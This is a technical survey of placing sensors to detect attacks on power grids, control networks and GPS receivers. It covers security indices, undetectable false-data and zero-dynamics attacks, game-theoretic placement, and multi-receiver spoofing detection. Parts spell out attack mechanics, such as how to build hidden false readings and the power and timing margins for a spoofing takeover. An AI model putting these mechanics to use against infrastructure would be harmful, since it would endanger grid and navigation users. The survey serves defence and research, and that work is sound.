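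Knowledge of $H$ is a demanding requirement. The matrix depends on which lines are in service, and that changes with maintenance and faults. Suppose the line between buses 2 and 3 is out and the attacker doesn't know. They subtract 0.1 from its flow reading to hide a change to the first meter, and the operator sees power flowing on a disconnected line. (Operators can also change line reactances on purpose to make the attacker's knowledge out of date, as a later section explains.)

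The same outage helps an attacker who does know about it. With three flow meters and that line out, the first meter is the only one that depends on the angle at bus 2, so the attacker can falsify it without altering any other meter, and its security index falls from 2 to 1. A layout that is adequate in normal operation may not be during an outage, so the operator should also compute the index for likely outages.

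Anand and colleagues note that an operator with an accurate model can easily detect an attack built on a rough model, but an operator with a rough model may blame the discrepancy on the model's errors. *ConAML* showed that keeping $H$ secret is a weak defence.

The weakest assumption is probably that an attacker can't change the readings from protected meters. A fence or lock keeps people away from the meter, and encryption protects the reading on its way to the control centre, but neither helps if the attacker changes the reading in the computer that stores it, which is one of the routes that Liu and colleagues consider. The 2009 report suggests that an attacker could obtain $H$ by breaking into the control centre, and the same intrusion might give access to the readings, including those from protected meters. Phasor measurement units are also vulnerable because they usually take their time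 from satellite navigation signals, which an attacker can spoof.

If the protected set has exactly $n$ meters, an attacker who gets into any one of them can again carry out a hidden attack, although it may also require changes to several unprotected meters. To withstand the loss of any one protected meter, the remaining protected meters must still determine the state. In the three-bus grid, this means protecting three of the four meters instead of two.

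## Placing sensors in systems that change over time

The calculations for power grids used one set of readings at a time. A vehicle or a water network follows known dynamics, so each reading has to agree with earlier readings as well as with the other sensors. This lets an operator catch some false readings that would pass in a single snapshot. However, an attacker who falsifies commands can also use the dynamics to drive the process into a state that the sensors don't show.

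### Recovering the state from partly false readings

Let the state $x$ have $n$ components, and let $p$ sensors measure the process:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t).$$

The attacker chooses at most $s$ sensors and can add any error to their readings, so the entries of $a(t)$ for all other sensors are zero. The operator knows $A$, $C$ and $s$, but not which sensors are compromised. The model leaves out noise. It also leaves out legitimate commands, since the operator can calculate their effect and subtract it.

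A system is observable from a set $K$ of sensors if their true readings over $n$ time steps determine the state. If $C_K$ contains the rows of those sensors, this means that the matrix

$$O_K = \begin{pmatrix} C_K \\ C_K A \\ \vdots \\ C_K A^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank $n$. If the rank is lower, some nonzero $v$ satisfies $O_K v = 0$, and adding $v$ to the state changes none of these sensors' readings.

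The operator can recover the state despite $s$ compromised sensors if and only if the system stays observable when any $2s$ sensors are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada call this property $2s$-sparse observability. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi published an equivalent condition in 2014, and Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha covered the continuous-time case in 2015.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose that removing some $2s$ sensors makes the system unobservable. Then there is a nonzero change $v$ in the state that affects only those $2s$ sensors. Split them into two groups of $s$. If the true state is $x$, the attacker can make the first group read as if the state were $x+v$. The second group's readings are consistent with $x$, and the other sensors' readings are consistent with both states. The operator would see the same readings if the true state were $x+v$ and the attacker had falsified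 the second group, so no algorithm can tell which state is right.

The converse is similar. If two different states both explain the readings, each with at most $s$ false sensors, then the difference between the states affects at most $2s$ sensors. This is impossible if the system is observable without those sensors.

Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the true state. As in a power grid, an attack stays hidden only if the altered readings fit some false state $x+v$, where $v$ affects none of the sensors the attacker leaves alone. The operator can therefore detect any attack on $s$ sensors if the system stays observable without any $s$ of its sensors. Detection requires at least $s+1$ sensors, and recovery requires at least $2s+1$.

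Checking these conditions directly takes a lot of computation. With 20 sensors and $s = 3$, there are 38,760 sets of six sensors whose removal must be tested. With 100 sensors and $s = 10$, there are more than $10^{20}$ sets. The general problem is NP-hard, as is computing the security index of a power grid, which is closely related to the special case $A = I$.

The operator can take a shortcut when each eigenvalue of $A$ has only one eigenvector, up to scale. In that case, removing sensors makes the system unobservable only if some eigenvector affects none of the remaining sensors. The operator can count the sensors that each eigenvector affects and take the smallest count, $q$. The system stays observable after losing any $q-1$ sensors, so the operator can detect attacks on up to $q-1$ sensors and recover the state when fewer than $q/2$ are attacked.

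Recovering the state is a separate calculation. The operator can set aside each possible group of $s$ sensors in turn and check whether the readings from the rest fit a single state. Under the $2s$ condition, any state that fits them is the true one. For 20 sensors and $s=3$ this takes at most 1,140 checks, but the number again grows quickly. Fawzi and co-authors also proposed a convex approximation, which is much faster but can fail where the exhaustive search succeeds.

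### Position and velocity sensors

Take an object that moves along a line at constant velocity. Its state is its position and velocity, and with one-second time steps

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A position sensor has the row $(1, 0)$. Two successive readings also give the velocity, so one such sensor makes the system observable. A velocity sensor has the row $(0, 1)$. Velocity sensors alone cannot determine where the object started, however many there are or however long they run.

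With three position sensors, the operator can remove any two and still recover the state from the third, so the layout tolerates one compromised sensor. A layout with one position sensor and four velocity sensors tolerates none, because the velocity sensors alone can't determine the position. The operator can't even be sure of detecting a compromised sensor. If an attacker adds 5 m to every position reading, all five sensors remain consistent with an object 5 m further along.

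The shortcut gives the same answer. $A$ has one eigenvector, $(1, 0)$, a pure change of position, and only position sensors respond to it. The operator therefore needs $2s+1$ position sensors to recover the state when $s$ sensors are compromised, however many velocity sensors there are.

The velocity sensors do limit the form the false data can take. A position error that grew by 1 m every second would imply a speed that would not match the velocity readings. An operator with reliable readings from before the attack would also notice a sudden jump of 5 m. But real velocity sensors have errors. If the operator has to tolerate a discrepancy of 0.1 m/s, an attacker can shift the position by 6 m in a minute without setting off the alarm.

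The rank condition also tests only whether a system is observable, not how strongly. Suppose each velocity sensor also responded to position, by 0.001 m/s per metre. The system would then be observable from any one of the five sensors and would formally tolerate two compromised sensors. But a false shift of 5 m would change each velocity reading by only 0.005 m/s, which noise could easily hide.

### False commands that the sensors miss

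In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker sends false commands whose effects on the measured quantities cancel out. The sensors all work correctly, but the unmeasured part of the state changes.

For example, suppose a command $d$ lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, while $x_2$ itself raises $x_1$:

$$x_1(t+1) = 0.5x_1(t) + x_2(t) - d(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = 0.5x_2(t) + d(t).$$

The only sensor measures $x_1$. Without commands, both quantities decay to zero, so the system is stable. If the system starts at rest and the attacker sends $d(t) = 0.01 \times 1.5^t$, the rise in $x_2$ almost exactly cancels the direct effect of the command on $x_1$. The reading never moves by more than 0.01 and soon returns towards zero, but $x_2$ reaches 33 after 20 steps.

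A second sensor on $x_2$ removes the attack, because any command that leaves $x_2$ at zero must be zero. Moving the existing sensor to $x_2$ would also expose the false commands, but the operator would then have no information about $x_1$, because $x_1$ doesn't affect $x_2$.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Geometrical Characterization of Sensor Placement for Cone-Invariant and Multi-Agent Systems*, give the general condition in continuous time. For $\dot x = Ax + Bd$ and $y = Cx$, the attack $d(t) = -e^{s_0 t}d_0$ is undetectable exactly when some nonzero $\zeta$ satisfies

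$$\begin{pmatrix} s_0 I - A & B \\ C & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \zeta \\ d_0 \end{pmatrix} = 0.$$

The number $s_0$ is called a zero of the system. The attack grows if $s_0$ is positive and fades if it is negative. The vector $\zeta$ is the difference between the true initial state and a false initial state that would produce the same readings without an attack. In the example above, the attack left a trace of 0.01 because the attacker started from rest and did not match this difference exactly.

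Earlier work showed that an operator could block these attacks by putting sensors on every neighbour of each node that might be attacked. Chen and colleagues found that one sensor is enough in some systems. Their result covers stable systems in which nonnegative quantities stay nonnegative under nonnegative inputs, and in which every state influences every other, directly or through intermediate states. In these systems, if an attack enters at a single state, a sensor on any state rules out every undetectable attack that doesn't decay.

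This works because every entry of $(s_0I - A)^{-1}$ is positive when $s_0 \ge 0$. A constant or growing attack therefore pushes every state in the same direction, so its effects can't cancel at the sensor. The result doesn't apply to the two-state example because the command pushed the two states in opposite directions.

Hidden attacks that decay over time can still be possible after sensors are placed. Chen and colleagues simulated voltages in a line of four microgrid buses, with an attack on the first bus and a sensor on the third. The system's one real zero was $-1.25$, so the hidden attack fell to 29% of its initial size after one unit of time. During the attack, the readings were consistent with an initial value of 6.0 at the fourth bus, where the true value was 14.7. In a nine-bus example, the zero was about $-0.11$, and a hidden attack would take about six units of time to halve. An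 attack that decays can't destabilise a stable system, but a large one could still do damage before it fades.

The single-sensor result also doesn't apply to attacks at several points. If the attacker controls $m$ inputs, the operator needs $C(s_0I-A)^{-1}B$ to have rank $m$ for every $s_0 \ge 0$. This requires at least $m$ sensors, because with fewer the attacker can always combine inputs so that their effects cancel at every sensor. Even with enough sensors, their positions matter because the effects may still cancel.

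### How many components an attacker needs

*Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) defines the security index $\delta(i)$ of actuator $i$ as the smallest number of sensors and actuators, including $i$ itself, that an attacker must compromise to use that actuator without leaving any trace in the readings. If no such attack exists, the index is infinite. The index extends the security index for power grids to dynamical systems.

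The operator can compute it from $G$, the matrix of transfer functions from attack signals to readings. A set of components allows a hidden attack through actuator $i$ exactly when removing the column for $i$ doesn't lower the normal rank of the set's columns in $G$. Other components in the set can then cancel the effect of any signal the attacker sends through $i$, however large. For small systems, the operator can test all single components, then all pairs, and so on.

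In the two-state example, the index is 2 because the attacker must falsify the sensor as well as the actuator. The zero-dynamics attack above needed only the actuator, but the index doesn't count it because it left a trace of 0.01, which an operator would probably never notice with realistic noise. An earlier index does count such attacks because its looser definition of an undetectable attack allows for a different initial state.

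Adding a sensor never lowers an actuator's index. An unprotected sensor raises it by at most 1, but a protected one can raise it by more. Adding an actuator never raises the index, since the attacker gains another way to cancel effects. Engineers who add actuators to help a system survive breakdowns may therefore make it easier to attack.

The index is NP-hard to compute. It can also change completely with a small change in the model, which is a serious weakness for large systems. In one example from the paper, an actuator influences a protected sensor through a single coefficient of 0.01, and the actuator's index is infinite. If the coefficient falls to zero, the index falls to 1.

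Milošević and colleagues therefore propose a robust index $\delta_r$, which depends only on which components influence which. They treat an attack as a flow that enters at the actuator and spreads along these links towards the operator. The attacker can stop the flow at a sensor by falsifying its reading, or at a state by using another actuator to cancel the disturbance there. The smallest set of sensors and actuators that can stop the whole flow is a minimum cut, which standard algorithms find quickly. The robust index is the size of that cut plus 1 for the original actuator.

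Suppose three tanks stand in a row, and each exchanges water with its neighbours. Tanks 1 and 2 have pumps, and tanks 1 and 3 have level sensors. To misuse the first pump unnoticed, an attacker has to falsify the sensor reading from tank 1, and either falsify the reading from tank 3 or use the second pump to keep the disturbance from reaching tank 3. The robust index is therefore 3. Protecting the sensor on tank 1 makes the index infinite, but protecting only the one on tank 3 leaves it at 3 because the attacker can still use the second pump.

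In general, a new sensor is certain to raise an actuator's robust index if the actuator's influence can reach the sensor without passing through a state that another actuator controls directly. An unprotected sensor placed there raises the index by 1, and a protected one makes it infinite.

This rule leads to two placement problems:

- Unprotected sensors are cheap, so the operator sets a target increase for each actuator and looks for the smallest number of sensors that achieves it.
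- Protected sensors are expensive, so the operator fixes how many to buy and tries to make the robust index infinite for as many actuators as possible.

Both problems have diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one. Greedy selection therefore has a guarantee, unlike in the grid example, where protecting one meter seemed to achieve nothing. For protected sensors, the greedy choice secures at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible number of actuators. For unprotected sensors, the guarantee depends on how many actuators one sensor can help. If no sensor can help more than four, the greedy choice uses at most 2.1 times as many sensors as necessary.

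These guarantees apply to the robust index, which is only an upper bound on $\delta$. Milošević and colleagues compared the two on a 14-bus grid with five generators, seven voltage-angle sensors and four loads that an attacker could also manipulate. The generator at bus 3 had a robust index of 6, but its $\delta$ was only 2 when the bus and generator were separated from the rest of the grid. A high robust index therefore doesn't prove that an actuator is secure, although a low one is a reliable sign that it is vulnerable.

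The simulations also tested new sensors for the two most exposed generators. One unprotected sensor in any recommended place raised $\delta$ in all four grid configurations. One protected sensor made the robust index infinite but never made $\delta$ infinite. For the second generator, it raised $\delta$ by at least 3 every time. Computing the robust index took less than 0.01 seconds, while the time to compute $\delta$ grew exponentially with the number of sensors.

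### Placement as a game

Game theory treats the operator and the attacker as players with opposite goals. The operator chooses where to put sensors, the attacker chooses where to interfere, and a payoff measures the result. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

*A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues, 2018) studies a network in which one leader sets a reference value and the other vertices move towards their neighbours' values. The attacker injects signals at $f$ vertices, and the operator puts sensors on $f$ vertices. The operator maximises and the attacker minimises the attack's visibility, which is the largest possible ratio of the sensor signal's size to the attack signal's size.

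In a network with two-way links and no loops, the payoff for one attack and one sensor is the visibility, which is the number of links shared by the route from the leader to the attacked vertex and the route from the leader to the sensor. If all routes begin with the same link, the attacker does best by attacking the leader's only neighbour, where the visibility is 1 wherever the sensor is.

If the leader is between two branches, there is no equilibrium in fixed positions. A sensor on one branch can't detect an attack on the other, because the leader doesn't respond to its neighbours. The attacker therefore wants to be on the branch without the sensor, while the operator wants the sensor on the branch under attack.

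Here a randomised placement is optimal. If the operator tosses a coin to choose a branch and puts the sensor next to the leader on that branch, the expected visibility is 1/2 wherever the attacker strikes. An attacker who knows the location of a fixed sensor can reduce the visibility to zero. The operator can't guarantee more than 1/2, because an attacker can limit the expected visibility to 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose between the leader's two neighbours.

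Randomisation helps only if the attacker doesn't learn the result, and an operator who leaves a sensor in place for ten years can't rely on that. Pirani and colleagues found that with several attacks and sensors, an equilibrium in fixed positions may not exist, so they proposed a Stackelberg game, in which the operator chooses first and the attacker responds. This suits permanent sensors better. The results also favour two-way links over one-way ones. In a line of vehicles, the leader is best placed at either end, so that all the others are on one branch.

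Visibility is a questionable payoff, though. It considers the signal that the sensors detect most easily, while a real attacker would choose one that they detect least easily. Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2022), in *A Single-Adversary-Single-Detector Zero-Sum Game in Networked Control Systems*, make this objection to a later version of the game. Their payoff is the damage an attack can do while it stays below the alarm threshold:

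$$J_\tau(v_a, v_m) = \sup_a \|y_\tau\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y_m\|^2 \le 1.$$

The attacker injects a signal $a$ at vertex $v_a$, the operator measures vertex $v_m$, and the damage is the total energy of the disturbance at a target vertex $v_\tau$. Both players know the target, but the attacker can't attack it directly and the operator can't measure it.

An attack can do unlimited damage if the sensor is further from it than the target is. A rapidly oscillating signal weakens with every link it crosses, and it weakens more the faster it oscillates. The attacker can therefore raise the frequency and amplitude together, so that the target moves a great deal and the sensor hardly at all. If the sensor is at least as close to the attack as the target is, the worst-case damage is finite, provided the system has no zeros that allow a growing attack.

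Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a network of ten vertices with vertex 5 as the target. Only sensors at vertices 3 and 6 kept the damage finite for every possible attack. In one simulation, a 1.67 Hz attack at vertex 4 produced an energy of about 1.04 at both the target and vertex 3. The energy at vertex 2 was only 0.27, and the gap widened as the frequency rose.

The worst attack caused damage of 1.77 with the sensor at vertex 3 and 1.47 with it at vertex 6. The optimal strategy chose vertex 6 with a probability of almost 100%, so randomising added practically nothing. The large gain came from avoiding the other seven positions, each of which allowed unlimited damage.

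Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2022), in *A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement*, repeated the exercise for a different ten-vertex network whose link strengths were uncertain by 5%. They sampled 450 versions of the network and measured the damage that an attack would not exceed in a given share of them. For a share of 92%, the best choice was always to measure vertex 6. For 85%, it was to measure vertex 6 with a probability of 94.72% and vertex 2 otherwise. The payoffs were:

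| Attacked vertex | Sensor at vertex 2 | Sensor at vertex 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4603 | 1.4856 |
| 10 | 1.5550 | 1.4803 |

With the optimal probabilities, the expected damage is about 1.4843 whichever of these vertices the attacker chooses. A fixed sensor at vertex 6 would limit it to 1.4856, so randomising reduces the damage by less than 0.1%. This difference is far too small to take seriously, because 450 samples guarantee, with only 92% confidence, that the estimated share of networks is within 6 percentage points of the true share. Raising the share from 85% to 92% changes the damage from an attack on vertex 10 by about twenty times the reduction from randomising.

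### Larger networks and unknown targets

These games take much more computation as the network grows. A ten-vertex network with one known target has 81 combinations of attack and sensor locations, and each needs its own optimisation. A 100-vertex network has 9,801 combinations. If the model is uncertain and each combination is optimised for 450 samples of it, that makes 4.4 million optimisations. Three sensors could be placed in the larger network in 156,849 ways, not counting the possible attack locations.

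Centrality-based allocation replaces this search with a ranking. A centrality measure scores each vertex by its position in the network, and the operator puts sensors on the highest-scoring vertices. Degree centrality, for example, counts a vertex's neighbours, while closeness centrality is high when a vertex's average distance to the others is small. Both measures are quick to compute even for thousands of vertices, and neither requires exact link strengths.

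The ranking can be badly wrong if it ignores the target. In a line of seven vertices with the target at vertex 1, vertex 4 has the highest closeness centrality. But an attack at vertex 2 is one link from the target and two from vertex 4, so a sensor at vertex 4 allows unlimited damage in the model of Nguyen and colleagues. Only a sensor at vertex 2 or 3 keeps the damage finite.

The operator can use the condition on distances to exclude such positions quickly. Any route to the target passes through one of its neighbours, so a sensor is close enough to every possible attack exactly when it is on or directly linked to each of the target's neighbours. The operator can discard the vertices that fail this condition and compare the rest by centrality or the full payoff.

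Sometimes no vertices are left. For example, if the target is in the middle of the same line, no single sensor is close enough to attacks from both sides, but sensors on both of the target's neighbours solve the problem. In this model the target responds only to its neighbours, so if it has $d$ neighbours and the operator measures them all, the energy at the target is at most $1/d$ of their combined energy. This holds for any number of attacks elsewhere in the network, as long as the attacker can't falsify the sensors or attack the target directly.

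However, the operator may not know the target. A single sensor can keep the damage finite for every possible target only if it is on a vertex with a direct link to all the others. Few large networks have such a vertex. Without one, the operator has to use more sensors or decide which parts of the system matter most.

These games also assume that the attacker interferes only with commands and that the sensor readings are true. An attacker who can also falsify the reading at the chosen vertex removes the limit on damage, so a placement that is optimal in the game may still need a protected sensor.

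### Wrong models and limited actuators

An attacker who relies on cancellation needs an accurate model of the system. Milošević and colleagues simulated two vehicles that should stay 10 units apart. The attacker falsified the commands to the first vehicle and the position reading from the second. With the right model, the reading looked normal. When the attacker's model used 0.11 for a coefficient that was actually 0.10, the reading deviated from its expected value and exposed the attack.

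A simpler attack did better in this test. The attacker replayed the second vehicle's normal position and stayed hidden without knowing the coefficient. This works while the operator's commands are constant, but a change in them can expose the attack, because the vehicle should respond and the replayed reading doesn't. An attacker who has access to enough sensors and actuators and an exact model can avoid both problems. Anand and colleagues call this a covert attack and note that it is provably undetectable.

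Model errors also hurt the operator, as they do in power grids. The $2s$ condition assumes that $A$ and $C$ are exact, but industrial processes drift from their models as equipment ages.

The linear models also leave out the limits of real actuators. Unlimited damage in the game requires ever faster and larger signals, which no pump or motor can produce. A sensor position that allows unlimited damage in the model might allow only modest damage when the actuator is a slow valve, so the operator should repeat the calculation with the actuator's real limits.

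A limit on the actuator can also end a growing zero-dynamics attack. In the two-state example, suppose the command can't exceed some value $D$. The attack stays hidden until it requires a command larger than $D$. After that, it can no longer cancel the effect of $x_2$, and the reading of $x_1$ soon jumps to about $0.5D$. This sets off the alarm, but by then $x_2$ has reached about $1.5D$. Whether the limit protects the system depends on how large an $x_2$ the system can withstand.

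## How spaced receivers restrict a satellite-navigation spoofer

Unlike false data injected over a network, a satellite-navigation spoofer's radio waves usually reach every receiver in range. An attacker can easily choose the position that one receiver reports, but controlling the positions that several report at once is much harder because when a signal reaches each one depends on the transmitter's location.

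### Position from arrival times

Each satellite of GPS, the US navigation system, broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. A receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light $c$ to get the distance. Its clock is much less accurate than the satellites' atomic clocks, and a clock error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to every distance, so engineers call the result a pseudorange. For satellite $i$ at position $s_i$ and receiver $j$ at position $p_j$ with clock error $\delta_j$, it is

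$$R_{ij} = |p_j - s_i| + c\,\delta_j.$$

The three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites.

Standard civilian GPS signals use published codes, so anyone with a signal generator can imitate them. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Navigation systems are easy prey for hackers* (2016) describes a demonstration in which researchers set a navigation device to guide a car to Düsseldorf. The arrow on the map moved towards the city while the device stayed in the room. A receiver with five or more signals can check whether they agree, but an attacker who falsifies all of them can make them consistent, as in a hidden attack on a power grid.

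Digital signatures don't solve the problem, because an attacker can delay a signed message without changing it. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) built a spoofer that receives genuine signals near the victim, delays each satellite's signal by a different amount and retransmits them, all in less than 24 milliseconds. Receivers that check signatures from Galileo, the European system, are required to keep time only to within 18 seconds to 5 minutes, so they would not detect the delay. Using radio equipment costing less than 1,500 dollars, the spoofer moved a receiver's reported position by almost 4,000 km. Commercial receivers could not yet verify the signatures, so the tests used ordinary signals and left their contents unchanged.

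### One antenna, one false position

Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues (2011), in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, worked out what changes when the victim has several receivers. Suppose the attacker imitates satellite $i$ from an antenna at $q_i$ and shifts the time of transmission by $t_i$. Leaving out the receiver's own clock error, which affects every signal equally, receiver $j$ measures

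$$R_{ij} = |p_j - q_i| + c\,t_i.$$

If a single antenna at $q$ sends all the signals, the distance $|p_j - q|$ is the same for every imitated satellite. The receiver can't distinguish this distance from a clock error, so it doesn't affect the computed position. To make the receiver compute any false position $p'$, the attacker sets $c\,t_i$ to $|p' - s_i|$ plus a constant.

Every receiver in range of a single spoofing transmitter reports the same false position $p'$, wherever the receiver really is. Only their clock errors differ. For two receivers 10 metres apart, the difference is at most 33 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel between them. If a ship has one receiver at the bow and another at the stern, and both report the same place, their signals are probably coming from a single transmitter.

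Two ordinary receivers can therefore expose this attack without any change to the satellites or the signals. Comparing their computed positions also works against an attacker who wants to falsify only the time, for instance at an electricity substation, because the false signals would still make both receivers compute the same position.

### Keeping the receivers apart

To pass the comparison, the attacker has to preserve the formation, meaning the distances between the receivers. For two receivers, the pseudoranges from imitated satellite $i$ differ by

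$$R_{i1} - R_{i2} = |p_1 - q_i| - |p_2 - q_i|.$$

The time shift $t_i$ has cancelled out, so the attacker can change this difference only by moving the antenna. For the receivers to report the false positions $p'_1$ and $p'_2$ with equal clock errors, it must equal

$$b_i = |p'_1 - s_i| - |p'_2 - s_i|.$$

The antenna that imitates satellite $i$ has to be at a point whose distances from the two receivers differ by $b_i$. These points form one sheet of a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the nearer receiver. By the triangle inequality, a point's distances from the two receivers can't differ by more than the distance between the receivers, so no antenna position works if $|b_i|$ is larger than that.

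In an example from the paper, the receivers are at $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$, and the attacker wants them to report $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$. The distance between them is 2 in both cases. The attacker imitates three satellites and is free to choose the positions that the false signals give for them:

| Claimed satellite position | Required difference $b_i$ | Where the surface crosses the line between the receivers |
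|---|---|---|
| $(-3,-2,0)$ | $\sqrt{13} - 5 \approx -1.39$ | $x \approx 0.70$ |
| $(-2,0,0)$ | $2 - \sqrt{8} \approx -0.83$ | $x \approx 0.41$ |
| $(-2,2,0)$ | $\sqrt{8} - 2 \approx 0.83$ | $x \approx -0.41$ |

The surfaces never meet, because the difference has only one value at any point. The attacker therefore needs three antennas, one on each surface. Two satellites that required the same difference could share an antenna.

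Each additional receiver adds another surface that the antenna must be on. In the paper's example, the third receiver is at $(1,5,0)$ and the fourth is at $(10,0,0)$, and the attacker wants to move them to $(1,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$. These moves change the two receivers' distances from the others, but the calculation is the same. For the first satellite in the table, the third receiver reduces the surface to a curve, and the fourth reduces the curve to two points, at about $(6.17,\ 0.03,\ 6.30)$ and $(6.17,\ 0.03,\ -6.30)$.

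The possible positions for the antenna that imitates one satellite are:

| Receivers | All sent to one false position | Formation preserved, civilian signals | Formation preserved, military signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anywhere | One surface for each claimed satellite position | One surface |
| 3 | Anywhere | One curve for each claimed position | One curve |
| 4 | Anywhere | Two points for each claimed position | Two points |
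| 5 or more | Anywhere | One point for each claimed position | One point |

The last row assumes that the receivers don't all lie in one plane. If they do, the mirror image of any valid antenna position across that plane is also valid, because it is the same distance from each receiver as the original. With receivers on a flat deck, one of the two positions is below the deck and probably useless to the attacker.

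These results also assume that the victim checks the receivers' clocks against each other. Without that check, only the positions of the other antennas would be restricted. The attacker could put the first antenna almost anywhere, because the resulting discrepancy would be treated as clock error.

### Civilian and military signals

An attacker spoofing civilian signals can choose the satellites' claimed positions, and so move the surfaces, curves and points to more convenient places. Tippenhauer and colleagues note that standard receivers did not check whether the claimed positions were plausible.

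Military signals use secret codes, so the attacker can only record, delay and retransmit them. The claimed satellite positions are therefore the true ones, which restricts the attacker to one surface, curve or set of points from which to transmit each satellite's signal. The attacker also can't send a signal before receiving it, so they can't set a receiver's clock ahead without changing its reported position, though they can set it back as far as they like.

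Signed civilian signals restrict the attacker in a similar way. The attacker can still mislead a single receiver, as Motallebighomi and colleagues showed, but can't invent satellite positions. Signatures and spaced receivers therefore work better together than alone. A receiver can get some of the benefit of signatures by comparing the claimed positions with an almanac, a table of the satellites' orbits.

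If the spoofed signals report the satellites' true positions and there are five or more receivers, the attacker's antenna can be at only one point, which is very hard to reach. To shift the whole formation 5 km east, for example, the attacker would have to place the antenna 5 km west of the real satellite, more than 20,000 km above the Earth.

In practice the attacker's antenna can be much closer to the receivers, because receivers make errors. For receivers within 10 metres of each other, an antenna 1 km away in the right direction produces path differences within about 5 cm of the correct ones, and pseudorange errors are usually much larger than that. The geometry therefore restricts the antenna's direction much more than its distance. Spoofing a well-spread formation is difficult but possible. The attacker needs a separate transmitter in the right part of the sky for each imitated satellite,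 perhaps on drones or tall buildings, and has to keep them all in position as the vehicle moves.

### Reaching each receiver separately

The spacing of the receivers restricts an attacker only if each false signal reaches all of them. An attacker who stands next to the receivers, or uses narrow beams and shielding, can send each one its own set of signals. The attacker can then control what every receiver reports and make the reported positions match the receivers' real layout. This requires at least one antenna per receiver, so extra receivers add some work but don't make the attack impossible in principle.

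This matters for the cargo truck in Tippenhauer and colleagues' motivating case, where a thief falsifies the position that a tamper-proof unit reports to a monitoring centre, then drives away with the load. A thief in the cab may be able to cover each antenna or feed it a signal by cable, which a spoofer targeting a ship from a distant hill can't do.

The paper suggests hiding one receiver or moving it around the vehicle. This works only while the receiver's position is secret, because an attacker needs that position to calculate the right signals. The receivers also need a secure way to exchange their results, such as a cable, or the attacker could falsify the comparison.

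### Taking over from the real satellites

A spoofer has to make a receiver that is already following genuine signals switch to the false ones, preferably without the receiver losing contact. Tippenhauer and colleagues tested this by connecting a signal generator to a civilian receiver by cable. They sent false signals that matched the receiver's true position for a minute, then slowly moved the false position away. They tested each setting five times.

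The takeover worked reliably when the false signals were at least 2 dB stronger than the genuine ones, or about 1.6 times as powerful. The timing had to be accurate to within 75 nanoseconds, so the attacker had to know the distance to the receiver to within 22.5 metres. If the attacker used several antennas, their signals had to be aligned in time to within 80 nanoseconds. The takeover was still smooth when the assumed starting position was wrong by 100 metres, although the reported position jumped when the attack began.

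Those limits apply to one old receiver, and the cable removed the noise and reflections of a real radio link. The limits are also loose compared with the formation check, which can react to an error of a few metres. But a small timing error on one of the attacker's antennas shifts all the reported positions by nearly the same amount, so it barely affects the formation. The attacker still has to put the antennas in the right places to pass the check.

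### Setting the alarm

With perfect measurements, any change in the formation would reveal an attack. Real positions contain errors, so the operator has to choose a threshold.

Suppose two receivers are $d$ metres apart in a known direction, and the errors in their measured positions along that direction are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The measured spacing then has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Its average is $d$ in normal operation and zero when one antenna spoofs both receivers. The system raises an alarm when the measured spacing falls below a threshold $\tau$.

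With $\sigma = 1$ metre, $d = 5$ metres and $\tau = 2.5$ metres, the system raises a false alarm in about 4% of normal checks and misses the attack in about 4% of checks during an attack. Lowering $\tau$ to 1 metre cuts false alarms to about 0.2% but raises missed attacks to 24%. Placing the receivers 10 metres apart, with $\tau = 5$ metres, reduces both rates to about 0.02%. At one check per second, that is still about 18 false alarms a day, so the operator would probably wait for several alarms in a row before responding.

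Errors at nearby receivers are not independent, however. Both receivers use the same satellites through nearly the same stretch of atmosphere, so much of the error is common to both and cancels when the system compares their positions. If the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the spacing is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, two receivers 1.6 metres apart would do as well as two receivers with independent errors 5 metres apart.

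In *Multi-Receiver GPS Spoofing Detection*, Jansen, Tippenhauer and Pöpper (2016) used this correlation to place receivers much closer together than earlier researchers had thought possible. They also built the first working version of the detector and tested it with genuine and spoofed signals. In January 2016, before the paper appeared, Ruhr-Universität Bochum reported an interim minimum spacing of two to three metres, with more errors at shorter distances. That spacing is practical on a truck or ship but too large for phones and electronic tags.

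The interim figure is based on measurements from a roof, which the team chose for its reliable reception. In a street between tall buildings, a receiver may pick up a signal that has bounced off a wall and travelled further than the direct one. Two receivers a few metres apart can pick up different reflections, so their errors are less correlated and the operator needs a wider spacing or more tolerance. A threshold based on rooftop measurements could produce many more false alarms in such a street.

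### Antenna arrays for smaller vehicles

A vehicle that is too small for spaced receivers can carry several antennas connected to one receiver. If two antennas are 10 cm apart, a signal's path to one is at most 10 cm longer than its path to the other. Pseudoranges have errors of metres, so they can't reveal this difference. But the wavelength of the main civilian GPS signal is about 19 cm, so a 10 cm difference shifts the phase by about half a cycle. The receiver can use such phase differences to calculate the direction a signal came from.

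Inside GNSS's *A Multi-Antenna Defense* describes a detector that compares measured phases with those expected from the real satellites. The developers ran it on a roof for several days without an attack to check for false alarms. A single moving antenna can do a similar job. Inside GNSS's *Real World Spoofing Trials and Mitigation* describes trials in which researchers attacked receivers with one or two transmitting antennas and used a rotating antenna to measure the signals' directions.

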